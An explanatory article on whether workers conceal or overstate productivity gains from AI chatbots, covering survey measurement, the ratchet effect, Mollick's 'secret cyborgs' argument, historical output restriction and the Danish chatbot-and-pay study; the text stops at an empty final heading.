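# Worker incentives to conceal, resist or underreport AI productivity gains

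## What workers can hide, and how AI's effect on productivity is measured

Workers who use artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs often know better than their employers how much time it saves them, and some have reason to keep quiet about it. For example, an office worker who spends five hours every week writing a sales report might produce an equally good one in two hours with a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Handing it in early may bring praise, or it may bring a second report. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for employers' tendency to raise targets once workers show they can do more. If the worker instead hands the report in at the end of the day, when the manager expects it, there is no penalty and the worker has three free hours.

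The worker can hide three things: that they use AI, how much time it saves, and the method. The time saved is the fall in the hours the worker needs to do the same work at the same quality, which is three hours in this case. The method is the prompts, the template and the checking routine behind the two-hour report. Workers can disclose one of these and hide the others. One worker might openly say they use ChatGPT but put the saving at twenty minutes. Another might boast about the three hours but never show a colleague how to get them. Workers can also overstate, and those whose boss demands AI use may claim use or savings that do not exist.

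A worker may also give different answers about AI to a manager, a colleague, a client and a survey researcher. The manager sets workload and pay. Colleagues may think less of the worker, or may copy the method and catch up. If AI cuts a task from five hours to two, a client who pays by the hour would expect a bill for two. A survey researcher cannot promote or fire anyone, but people like to look good even to strangers, a tendency called social desirability bias. A statement that some percentage of workers "hide AI" therefore means little unless we know what they hide and from whom.

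Employers and the press discuss shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval or knowledge, more often than concealed productivity gains. Either can occur without the other. A manager may know that a worker uses the company's chatbot but not know how much time it saves. A worker who pastes sales figures into a personal account, gets a poor draft and spends any time saved repairing it has used shadow AI without gaining anything. Many firms also evidently know about AI tools they did not pay for. Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) describes a European Central Bank survey in which two-thirds of companies said that their employees use AI tools, while only about a quarter said that they invest in AI directly.

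### From a faster task to the national statistics

*Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods handbook, defines labor productivity as the real quantity of goods and services produced divided by the hours worked. The three hours saved on the sales report raise that ratio only if they lead to more output or fewer hours worked.

Whether time saved with AI raises productivity depends on how it is used. If a worker keeps it as slack during paid hours, to read the news or work at an easier pace, output and hours stay the same, so productivity does not change. If the worker starts on the next job instead, output rises. If the employer cuts a 40-hour week to 37 paid hours for the same work, output per hour rises by about 8 percent.

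Extra work improves a firm's accounts, though, only if the firm sells more or pays for fewer hours, so an additional internal report that nobody needs doesn't improve them. Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe* reproduces a European Central Bank text that attaches two conditions to its own estimate of time saved: workers have to turn the freed hours into extra output, and the employer has to be able to use the extra capacity.

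U.S. productivity statistics count slack as work, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes coffee breaks and machine downtime in hours worked and subtracts only vacations and other paid leave. The bureau's *Labor Productivity Hours Data Information* explains that, for most workers, the agency starts with the paid hours employers report for nonsupervisory and production staff, then scales them down for leave. A salaried clerk who quietly goes home at two instead of five is therefore still counted as working until five. The headline measure also leaves out general government, because statisticians estimate government output mainly from what the staff earn, and a series built that way tends to imply little or no productivity growth. Time saved by a civil servant would therefore not change the headline figure, even if they reported the savings and filled the time with useful work.

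The latest such figure, from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. It combines every cause of growth, from better machines to better management, so nobody can read AI's share directly from it, let alone the share that workers hide.

### Five kinds of data and whose honesty they depend on

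Most estimates of time saved come from asking workers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) uses the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. People who used generative AI (software that produces text, images and the like) for their job in the past week say how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, choosing from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. Everyone else counts as saving zero. By this method, AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024.

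An office worker who denies using AI therefore removes both a user and the three hours saved from the data. Even an honest worker has to guess how long the week's work would have taken without AI, and the answers vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports responses to a similar question from people who had used AI at work in the previous week. Of these, 31 percent said they had saved one to two hours and 15 percent said more than four, but 10 percent said they had saved no time and 3 percent said using AI had made their work take longer.

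Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Nine percent said that AI saves them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all reported hours saved. National estimates therefore depend heavily on whether a small minority of workers remember their savings accurately and report them honestly, and these workers have the most to hide or boast about.

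Employer surveys question someone who speaks for the firm. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, yet 89 percent of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. Executives can report only what they know, and if staff keep their saved hours as slack, an executive can truthfully answer that sales per employee have not changed. Executives also have motives of their own. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, suggests that security concerns may once have made firms reluctant to admit using AI, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. Allen adds that whether this bias is large enough to matter is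 an open question.

Usage logs are the records that AI companies or employers keep of what people type into the tools. They record use directly, so they don't depend on workers being willing to admit to it. But the AI companies' researchers must sort the chats into kinds of work, usually without knowing the user's occupation, and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that this sorting works poorly. The paper compared its own survey with published logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. More than 15 percent of the OpenAI chats were classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. The logs also contain nothing about people who do not use AI, and counting chats does not measure time saved. An employer's log misses AI use on personal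 phones, and workers with a usage target can inflate it with pointless queries.

Experiments depend least on workers' candor, because researchers time people doing a task with or without AI, or compare output before and after a firm brings in a tool. In a March speech, the European Central Bank (2026) cited one experiment in which ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent, and a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents who resolved 15 percent more issues per hour with an AI assistant. The speaker also called the aggregate signal "elusive". A timed writing task measures what a tool can do while researchers are watching, and the same person might write a report in two hours in the laboratory but take five hours at the office.

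Official productivity statistics take hours worked from employers' payroll reports and, for supervisors and the self-employed, from people's answers to a government household survey. The questions about hours don't mention AI, so workers can't distort the statistics by lying about it, but what they do with the time it saves still affects measured productivity.

### How common AI use at work is

Rates of AI use look consistent once they are sorted by how often a person must use AI to count as a user. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a random sample of American employees. Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, ran the survey for *AI at Work* (2026) with the polling firm Ipsos. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches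 44%* (2026) and Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) report European Central Bank research on the euro area.

| How often | Share of workers | Place and time (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day in the last week | about 13% | US, March | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Daily | 16% | US, August | Gallup |
| Daily | about 18% | Euro area, published November | Business Quarter |
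| At least weekly | about 30% | US, published August | Groundwork Collaborative |
| A few times a week or more | 32% | US, August | Gallup |
| At least one day in the last week | about 39% | US, March | U.S. Census Bureau |
| At least weekly | 44% | Euro area, published November | Business Quarter |
| At least monthly | 45% | US, summer | Lazer and colleagues |
| Any use for the job | 45% | US, second quarter | Bick and colleagues |
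| Any use for the job | 52% | Euro area, published August | Cyprus Mail |
| A few times a year or more | 53% | US, August | Gallup |
| Ever, for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% | US, March | U.S. Census Bureau |

The 13 and 39 percent figures have been converted to shares of all workers, because the Census Bureau published them as shares of AI users. Sorted this way, the American surveys agree fairly well: roughly one worker in seven uses AI daily, about a third weekly, and half at least now and then. But this agreement is weak evidence that workers answered honestly, because someone who would deny using AI to one polling firm would probably deny it to the next.

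Workers also use AI for only a small share of their working time. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports an estimate from the Real-Time Population Survey that workers used generative AI during 6.3 percent of American work hours in May. Given savings of 2.2 percent of work hours, that is about twenty minutes saved per hour of use. Use also varies a great deal between people who do much the same work, so a manager cannot tell from a job title who is using AI. Bick and Blandin's group found no task for which more than 70 percent of the workers who do it use AI, and for most tasks the share was under half.

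Firms report lower rates of AI use than workers do, but the difference is a poor measure of shadow AI because firms' rates also depend on how firms are counted and how the question is worded. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. But most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. Among firms with 250 or more employees the rate was 37 percent, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the overall rate at 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Late in 2025 the bureau also stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, and by Allen's calculation the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled.

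Allen also looked at a November 2025 survey of American executives, whose answers imply that 54 percent of the workforce is at firms that use large language models. In the same month, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Because the executives' figure is higher, Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the difference between surveys. That seems right about use, but the comparison is little evidence of how much time workers save, because an executive can know that the firm uses chatbots without knowing that the sales report now takes two hours.

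People who look at this evidence disagree about what workers are doing. Some think AI already saves a great deal of time and workers hide much of it from their employers. Others think there is little to hide, because the savings are small after counting the time spent checking and correcting the tools' output. Still others think workers overstate both their use of AI and its benefits, now that employers reward enthusiasm for it. And some argue that many workers who refuse the tools have good reasons to, whether or not the tools would save them time.

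## The view that workers are hiding large gains

The best-known argument that workers are hiding large gains from AI is a June 2023 post on the blog One Useful Thing by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Mollick used the term "secret cyborgs" for workers who had found ways to do much of their job with AI and were not telling their employers.

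Mollick's premise was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, help individuals before they help organizations. Early controlled studies had found time savings of 20 to 70 percent on many tasks, often with better results. But language models are inconsistent and make mistakes, which makes them bad company software, because an IT department can't install one and expect the same good result from everyone. An expert using one for their own work can spot the mistakes and try again. Mollick also cited decades of research on innovation, which found that people from plumbers to surgeons work out how to use general-purpose tools to make their own jobs easier. Some of their inventions could change a whole business. If that is right, individual employees know best what AI can do for their company, and managers find out only when those employees tell them.

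Mollick gave three reasons why workers don't tell their employers how they use AI. First, many companies had banned ChatGPT, often on vague legal grounds, and staff who got around the bans by using AI on their own phones couldn't explain how they did the work without admitting that they had broken a rule. Second, much AI output is worth more if readers think a person wrote it, because people judge text differently once they learn that it came from a machine. (Workers seem to expect this. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found in an experiment that they relied on AI less when others could see them using it, even though their performance suffered.) Third, workers feared that they were training their own replacements. Mollick asked whether a company would fire 90 percent of a worker's colleagues if the worker told the boss that they had automated 90 percent of their job.

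Workers may hide their AI use because their employer bans it or because they want their work to pass as human-made. Workers who fear being replaced also have a reason to hide how much time AI saves them and how they use it, even when their employer approves the tool. Many firms now know that their staff use AI, so the view that workers are hiding large gains depends more on this fear than it did in 2023.

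Mollick's only figure for how common the secrecy was came from what he called "a bit of an unscientific Twitter poll". Over half of the generative AI users who answered said they had used it without telling anyone, at least some of the time. People who follow an AI expert on Twitter are not typical workers, and anyone who had once sent an AI-drafted email without mentioning it could truthfully have said yes. The poll also did not measure time saved. Some later figures have the same limitation. For example, *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that workers at 90 percent of companies use chatbots and that most of them hide it from the IT department.

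In the 2023 post, Mollick argued that IT departments, consultants and strategy committees can't find the best uses of AI because they don't know the jobs well enough. He therefore advised companies to train staff at every level and give them places to share what they learn, such as a common library of prompts. To reduce fear, employers could guarantee that nobody will lose a job because of AI, or let workers spend the freed time on more interesting projects or go home early. For big discoveries, he suggested large rewards such as promotions, corner offices, the right to work from home forever and cash prizes worth a year's salary.

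### How Mollick restated the argument

Mollick's *Making AI Work* (One Useful Thing, May 2025) argues that workers report large gains from AI while companies report smaller ones partly because many workers hide what they do with it, and partly because companies have not reorganized their work around it. Users in a Danish study thought that AI halved their working time on 41 percent of their tasks, and American workers said that it cut 90-minute tasks to 30 minutes. Yet companies typically reported small to moderate gains, and there was no major effect on wages or hours worked by the end of 2024.

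As evidence of hiding, Mollick pointed out that only about 20 percent of workers use the official chatbot at most companies that provide one, while over 40 percent of American workers admit to using AI at work. The comparison is weak because workers who use ChatGPT instead of the company's chatbot add to the difference even if their managers know about it.

The 2025 post added two motives. Workers may suspect that nobody will reward them for revealing a gain, or that any gain "will just become an expectation that more work will get done", which is the ratchet effect.

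Mollick put this more bluntly in the Super Data Science Podcast interview *Wharton Prof Ethan Mollick on Why Your AI Strategy Is Already Obsolete* (2026), saying that people who are working 90 percent less will not want to give that up for free. But he said it is hard to know whether workers are right when they report that AI triples their performance on some tasks. He also gave an explanation that involves no secrecy. Software teams plan their work in fixed cycles with daily meetings, and a programmer who finishes all the code on the first day doesn't fit into that schedule.

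Later in 2026 Mollick made the argument in The Economist. According to the news site Hvylya, the essay described employees who fear punishment for using unapproved tools, others who doubt that the firm will share the gains, and some who "quietly work 90% less and see no reason to volunteer that information." Mollick argued that managers who can't see this rely on vendors' promises instead of evidence from their own staff. His remedies now had three parts, Hvylya reports: leaders who use AI themselves and make it safe to experiment, employees with real permission to try things, and a full-time team that builds on what they find.

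The essay was only partly about hiding. Mollick mainly criticized the habit of treating AI as ordinary software. Hvylya reports that he called IT departments the place where AI goes to die, because their job is to minimize risk. Microsoft's summary also says the essay blames cautious processes and IT governance for the slow progress. So Mollick, the leading proponent of the view, does not attribute all of the missing gains to workers' silence.

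Bick and colleagues estimated from a survey that AI saves 2.2 percent of all American work hours, or about 53 minutes a week if spread evenly over people who work 40 hours. If workers answered honestly, employers can't be missing more than this, even if every user hides all the time they save. The hidden total could be much larger only if workers also understated their savings to researchers.

### Output restriction before AI

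Factory workers hid how fast they could work long before chatbots existed. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who timed men at work, called deliberately slow work "soldiering". He distinguished plain laziness from "systematic soldiering", which workers adopted after thinking carefully about their own interests. He wrote that they did most of it for the purpose of "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done".

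According to Taylor, employers decided the most that each kind of worker should earn in a day. If they became convinced that a man could do more work, they sooner or later found a way to make him do it for little or no extra pay. But they judged how fast a job could be done only from hazy memories, casual observation and records of the quickest time so far, so every worker had an interest in nobody setting a new record. Older workers taught this to younger ones, and the group pressured anyone tempted by a temporary rise in earnings, because everyone who came afterwards would have to work harder for the old pay.

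The habit was strongest under piecework, in which the employer pays for each item. A worker whose employer had cut the price per piece two or three times after he sped up became determined to prevent another cut. Some men even held back their machines when they could have produced much more with no extra work. An office worker with a chatbot is in a similar position, because they too are concealing what a machine can do rather than saving their own strength.

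Taylor had a stake in the claim that workers were holding back, because he was promoting a system of management that promised to nearly double output by ending soldiering and inefficient methods. His evidence was his own timings and anecdotes. He also dismissed workers' fear that faster work destroys jobs, pointing out that machines had made shoes so cheap that the shoe industry employed more people than before. But growth in a trade over several decades does little to help a worker who loses a job this year.

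Later researchers who did not share Taylor's interest in the result found the same behavior. Taylor had blamed unions for some of it, but *Restriction of output among unorganized workers* (Mathewson, 1931) documented it among people who had no union. Researchers at Western Electric learned from interviews that informal groups of workers could regulate and slow the pace of work, then confirmed it by watching a group of men wire telephone equipment (Franke, 1978). The sociologist Donald Roy studied a piecework machine shop from the inside and reported in 1952 that its operators were holding back production "day in and day out". Keeping to a "bogey", an agreed ceiling on output, was only one of several ways they did this.

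Some office workers now describe doing much the same with AI. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analyzed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had conducted using a chatbot interviewer. One software developer said the programmers share their AI tools and tricks freely with each other but "completely hide it from management". This developer had finished one assignment in 16 minutes, didn't tell the employer, and took the rest of the day off for a long weekend. Some consultants hid time savings from clients who pay a fixed price but showed other consultants how they worked. Another worker removed filler from AI-written reports and sometimes added a grammatical error, because if you seem perfect "people start expecting certain standards from you".

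Van Nuenen and colleagues also suggest that time savings are easy to hide because nothing can detect effort that a worker did not make, even though software can flag text that looks machine-written. In the interviews where AI obscured how much labor had gone into the work, 82 percent of people described causing this or letting it happen, and under 6 percent described resisting it. Handing in AI-assisted work without comment can be enough to count toward the 82 percent. The participants were recruited from online job platforms, and nobody checked their accounts of their own behavior against what happened at work. The interviews show that some people conceal their time savings as Taylor described, but not how many do.

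### Why employers can't promise to leave targets alone

A ratchet hurts employers too, because they never learn how fast the work can go. They could try to fix this by promising not to raise the target, but economists have used formal models to show why workers tend not to believe such promises.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyzed an enterprise whose good results earn rewards now but bring more ambitious targets later. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that a factory manager earns a bonus of $10 for every unit above the target, and that each year the planners move the target halfway toward the latest output. One extra unit this year earns $10. But it also raises the target by half a unit next year, a quarter of a unit the year after, and so on, which costs the manager $5, then $2.50, then $1.25. If the manager discounts future money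 at 10 percent a year, those losses are worth $8.33 today, so only $1.67 of the $10 incentive is left. In general, if the bonus is b, the target moves by a share s of the gap each year, and the discount rate is r, the incentive that remains is

b × r / (r + s).

When s is zero, the manager gets the full incentive. Otherwise, the incentive shrinks as the manager cares more about the future (as r falls), so people who expect to stay in a job longest have the most reason to hold back.

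The planners in that example follow a fixed rule. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, 1985) studies planners who don't know how productive an enterprise is and who revise its incentives as they learn. Their position is closer to that of an ordinary manager. Suppose the manager of the worker with the five-hour sales report announces in January that anyone who finds a faster way to do their job can keep the time. In February the worker shows that the report takes two hours, so the manager now knows about three free hours a week. If the manager keeps the promise, the firm gives up three hours of work every week and learns nothing new, so it is tempting to assign a second report. Even a manager who was sincere in January might do this if the budget is cut or a new boss takes over in February. The worker can foresee this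 and so keeps quiet, and the firm gets nothing.

A contract could in theory fix the workload for years. Laffont and Tirole (1988) explain that organizations often can't make such commitments because contracts are expensive to write and it is hard to foresee everything. Firms therefore leave some people with discretion, and those people can use whatever others have revealed to them. For example, the firm may drop the sales report next year or want it in another format, and somebody has to decide how much work the new version is.

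Laffont and Tirole also allow for a continuous range of efficiency instead of two types, fast and slow. This makes "pooling", in which people of different ability behave identically, much more important. For example, workers who need one, two or three hours for the report may all hand it in after five. The continuous range also helps explain why workers might disclose only part of a saving. A person who needs two hours but admits to needing two and a quarter gives up almost nothing today and keeps an extra fifteen minutes every week afterwards. Employers who hear about some time savings should therefore expect the true savings to be larger.

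The model in Robert Gibbons's *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* (1987) may fit AI best. In it, only the worker knows how hard the job is. Gibbons showed that if neither the worker nor the firm can commit to its future behavior, no pay scheme will stop the worker from restricting output. When a chatbot makes a job easier, the person doing it notices first. Others with the same job can use the chatbot the same way, so one worker's disclosure can raise the target for the whole team.

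Some employers have raised targets without waiting for workers to disclose any gains. Mollman (2023), in *Wharton professor says employees are hiding A.I. use*, quotes a leaked video in which the head of a marketing firm tells staff that many writers now use only AI, and that he can do the work in about 30 minutes of an eight-hour day. He asks for 30 to 50 times the normal output. If he meant that a day's writing takes half an hour, a full day would yield 16 times as much, so his target was about two to three times what his own claim implied was possible. A writer at that firm who was saving less time than he claimed would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

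### What it would take to buy disclosure

In an example with invented numbers, a worker saves five hours a week with AI, keeps the time as slack for 50 weeks a year, and values each free hour at $30. The slack is worth $7,500 a year, or $22,500 over the three years the worker expects to keep it if nobody finds out. Revealing the method would end the slack and add a 5 percent chance of losing the job. Losing the job would cost the worker $40,000, so the added risk is an expected loss of $2,000. A worker who cares only about money and free time will therefore not reveal the method for less than $24,500.

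The smallest sufficient reward changes a great deal with the time horizon and the job risk:

| How long the worker could otherwise keep the time | No added job risk | 5% added risk | 20% added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $3,750 | $5,750 | $11,750 |
| One year | $7,500 | $9,500 | $15,500 |
| Three years | $22,500 | $24,500 | $30,500 |
| Five years | $37,500 | $39,500 | $45,500 |

In the three-year case with a 5 percent risk, a guarantee against layoffs would remove only $2,000 of the $24,500. A promise that workers can keep the time they save would remove $22,500, if they believed it. So of Mollick's proposals to reduce fear, letting people go home early could do far more than job security. Job security would matter more if workers thought layoffs were likely. At a 50 percent risk, the job loss alone would account for $20,000. Workers do seem to respond to this danger. The payroll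 company Deel cites an April 2026 survey by ResumeBuilder in which concealment was higher than average, at 74.3 percent, in companies that had already had layoffs.

The value of a free hour matters as much as the number of years. Someone who works from home can spend the hour as they like, but someone in an open office has to sit at a desk and look busy. If the office worker values the hour at $10 instead of $30, the three-year price falls from $24,500 to $9,500. The price also depends on how much time AI saves. At $30 an hour, with the same three years and job risk, a worker who saves one hour a week would reveal the method for $6,500, but one who saves eight hours would want $38,000. Lazer and colleagues found that a minority of workers account for most of the reported hours saved, so these workers are the most expensive to persuade.

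A firm should refuse to pay $24,500 for a method that only one person can use if each freed hour brings in $30 of extra output, because it would gain only $22,500 over three years. But if ten colleagues write the same kind of report and can save just as much time, the firm gains another $225,000. At a wage of $30 an hour, Mollick's prize of a year's salary would be about $60,000, which is more than enough to persuade the worker and still well below the firm's gain. However, the manager can't judge what the method is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterward. A large prize also attracts people with methods that don't work. The worker has to trust the firm to pay, much as they would have to trust it to leave the target alone. Researchers have tested in the field whether such payments work.

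### Competition and ambition

One objection is that competition should make workers reveal the gains. In an experiment, *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects, in which workers hold back output to avoid higher targets, without labor market competition and almost none with it, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers. An employer who raises the target for a fast worker may lose that worker to another firm, and where jobs are scarce, a worker who pretends to be slow may lose the job to someone faster.

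The experiment is good evidence that the ratchet effect is not inevitable, but the labor market can reward personal speed more easily than an AI method. Other employers can't see that a sales report took two hours. And once a worker has shown colleagues the prompts and the template, the firm can use them without the worker, so threatening to leave is less effective. The experiment is most relevant to people who can keep finding new methods, because they take that skill with them when they leave.

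Competition between firms may do more to expose hidden gains. If a rival uses AI to write reports in two hours and cuts its prices, the employer will demand faster work even if no worker discloses the gain. New hires may not know about an informal agreement to go slow, and managers can try the tools themselves. All this shortens the time a worker can expect to keep a gain secret. If that time falls from three years to six months, the price of disclosure in the illustration falls from $24,500 to $5,750. Large hidden gains are therefore more plausible where customers can't easily switch and managers can't easily judge how long the work should take.

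Ambitious workers may also profit from revealing what they can do. Suppose disclosure might bring a promotion worth $10,000 a year. A worker who counts only the next three years would value the promotion at $30,000, and would need about an 82 percent chance of getting it to make up for the $24,500. But a 10 percent chance is enough for someone who expects to benefit for ten years and could have kept the secret for only one. Early-career workers in fast-changing jobs may therefore speak up while settled colleagues stay silent. Mollick expects some people to come forward for this reason and suggests bringing them into the firm's AI team.

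However, an ambitious worker may be able to get ahead without revealing the method, by using the saved hours to produce more and letting the boss attribute it to talent. Van Nuenen and colleagues quote one person who "had AI do all the work" on a database design, at a leisurely pace, and whom coworkers now consult as the expert on the subject. In a case like this, the firm gets the design but credits the worker's talent rather than the AI, and nobody else learns how to do the same.

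## The view that there is little to hide

There is evidence that AI doesn't give most workers large productivity gains, so most have little to hide. On this view, chatbots speed up tasks that make up only a small part of most jobs. Checking AI output and other new chores take up some of the time saved, and workers spend most of the rest on other work. Employers see little extra output because workers produce little more than before, and many employers know that their staff use the tools.

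The main evidence comes from a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and matched their answers to government records. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their work hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The records showed no effect on their pay or hours.

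### How the Danish study worked

Denmark's national statistics office invited 115,000 people to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. The people invited worked in 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time on at least one typical task: teachers, journalists, legal professionals, accountants, financial advisors, office clerks, software developers, and people who work in marketing, HR, IT support or customer support. About 22 percent completed each survey. Keen AI users may be more willing to answer questions about AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the incentive to take part, and found that their results didn't depend on how willing people were to respond.

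They then linked each person's answers to monthly tax records of earnings, hours and occupation. Chatbot users earned about 7 percent more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots. But users had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots can't be the reason. A method called difference-in-differences removes such a gap by looking only at how it changes:

effect = (change in users' pay) − (change in non-users' pay)

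If pay rises by 5 percent for both chatbot users and non-users, the estimated effect is zero, even if users earned more to begin with. If users' pay rises by 7 percent instead, the estimated effect is 2 percent. This method assumes that the two groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted that earlier trend.

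The estimates for earnings, hourly wages and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects above 1 percent. Estimates for single occupations were less precise and generally ruled out only effects above 6 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with similar workers whose employers didn't, because workers have less control over their employer's policy than over their own habits. Encouragement raised the share of workers who used chatbots by 36 percentage points but made no difference to pay.

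The 2025 paper used pay records up to June 2024. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised version, extends them to December 2024. The estimated effects are still about zero, but the revision rules out only effects above 2 percent, so the often-quoted 1 percent limit is out of date.

### Why the savings were small

Experiments in some of the same occupations had found productivity gains above 15 percent. One reason for the difference is that the typical Danish user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day, and saved about 25 minutes on the days they did. Another is that researchers tend to run experiments on work that suits AI, such as writing marketing copy or computer code. In the revised figures, users saved an average of 3.0 percent of their hours, with marketing professionals saving 6.1 percent, software developers 5.6 percent and teachers 0.7 percent.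 According to Futurism, Humlum told Fortune that a broader survey of occupations finds "much smaller savings" than these favorable tasks suggest.

Chatbots also created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers in the 2025 paper, including some who didn't use them. Teachers had to check whether students had written their own homework, lawyers wrote rules for using AI, and programmers adjusted their coding assistants. Checking AI output and making sure it followed the rules made up 35 percent of the new AI-related work in the revised paper. A teacher who saves 20 minutes on a lesson plan and spends 20 minutes looking for AI-written essays has gained no time to hide. Workers reported how much time chatbots saved, and the survey did not subtract chores like this, so the net saving may be below 3 percent.

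Of the users who reported saving time, 85 percent said they would spend it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent mentioned more breaks or leisure. However, the question was what workers *expect* to do if a chatbot saves time on a task, and it is awkward to admit to taking more breaks. Humlum also asked whether the other tasks are productive. If they aren't, the employer gains nothing even when the worker is hiding nothing.

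### What employers already knew

When Mollick first wrote about secret cyborgs in 2023, one of the main reasons for secrecy was that many companies banned ChatGPT. By late 2024, 43 percent of the Danish workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, and another 21 percent said theirs allowed them. Only 6 percent reported a ban, and workers under a ban used chatbots at about a third of the usual rate. This implies that only about 1 percent of workers were breaking a ban, although some rule-breakers may have lied about it.

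Many workers had started using chatbots without their employer's help. Where the employer did not encourage chatbots, provide one or offer training, Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 40 percent of workers had used one for work and 7 percent did so daily. The share who had used one was 76 percent where the employer only encouraged use, and 93 percent where the employer also provided a chatbot and training. Some of these employers may have acted because their staff were already keen, so the policies may not explain the whole difference.

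People who think there is little to hide conclude that most AI use is no secret, and the Danish figures support them on this point. The 2025 paper estimates that 83 percent of workers use chatbots where employers encourage it and 47 percent do elsewhere. If so, nearly three in five users work for an employer who encourages them to use AI. Others use it with permission. Most of these people have no reason to hide their use.

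But an employer who has bought everyone a chatbot may still think the weekly sales report takes five hours. Many employers don't seem to be asking how long work takes with AI. In Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), a survey of Danish employees, almost half said their employer had made AI tools available, but half had no clear expectations for how they should use AI.

### Why unchanged pay fits both views

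If the worker with the sales report keeps the three saved hours as slack, their salary and paid hours stay the same. The tax records would look the same if the chatbot had saved them no time. We therefore can't tell from the Danish result on pay and hours whether gains are small or hidden.

| What is happening | Honest report of time saved | Pay | Paid hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains are small | Small | Same | Same | About the same |
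| Gains are large and workers keep them as slack | Large | Same | Same | Same |
| Gains are large and workers quietly do more | Large | About the same | Same | Higher |
| Gains are large and employers cut paid hours | Large | Same or lower | Lower | Same |

The records do provide evidence against the last row. If employers had cut paid hours by the full 3 percent that users said they saved, the study would probably have detected it.

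Pay would be a weak measure of productivity gains even if nobody hid them, because employers pass on only a small part of those gains. In earlier research cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, a firm that became 10 percent more productive typically raised pay by only 0.5 to 1.5 percent. At that rate, a 3 percent gain that every employer knew about would raise pay by less than half a percent, too little for the study to detect. If employers passed on a tenth of the gain, productivity would have to rise by 20 percent for pay to rise by 2 percent. Even at the highest cited rate, 26 percent for gains specific to one worker, productivity would have to rise by about 8 percent.

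Pay did not change even for the workers who reported the largest gains, the roughly 16 percent of users who said they saved more than an hour on each day they used a chatbot. Either they overestimated their savings, or they did not tell their employers about them, or their employers knew and did not pay them more. Flat pay is consistent with all three, so it does not show that the savings were small.

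Workers' pay stayed flat even where employers encouraged AI, provided a chatbot and trained people to use it. This counts against secrecy as the whole explanation, because pay should have risen at these firms if workers were only hiding AI from disapproving bosses. But workers at these firms can still fear a higher target, so they have a reason to hide the time saved even though everyone knows they use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that workers may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their work easier or more engaging. That is close to what workers gain when they keep the saved time as slack, since they too get an easier day for the same pay.

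Concealment could also bias the comparison between users and non-users. If some people denied using AI in the survey, the study counted them as non-users, and any effect on their pay would make the difference between the groups look smaller. This bias is probably minor, since a true effect of 2 percent would still show up as 1.6 percent if a fifth of the supposed non-users were secret users. The comparison between employers who encouraged AI and those who didn't would not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on workers admitting that they use AI.

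The revised paper is more cautious about what flat pay means. In 2025, Humlum and Vestergaard attributed flat pay to modest productivity gains and the weak effect of those gains on wages. In 2026, they argue that workplaces are reorganizing in ways that conventional statistics don't capture, and that the missing effects are "not evidence that nothing is happening". People who cite the study as proof that AI does little at work are relying on the 2025 interpretation.

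### What could separate small gains from hidden ones

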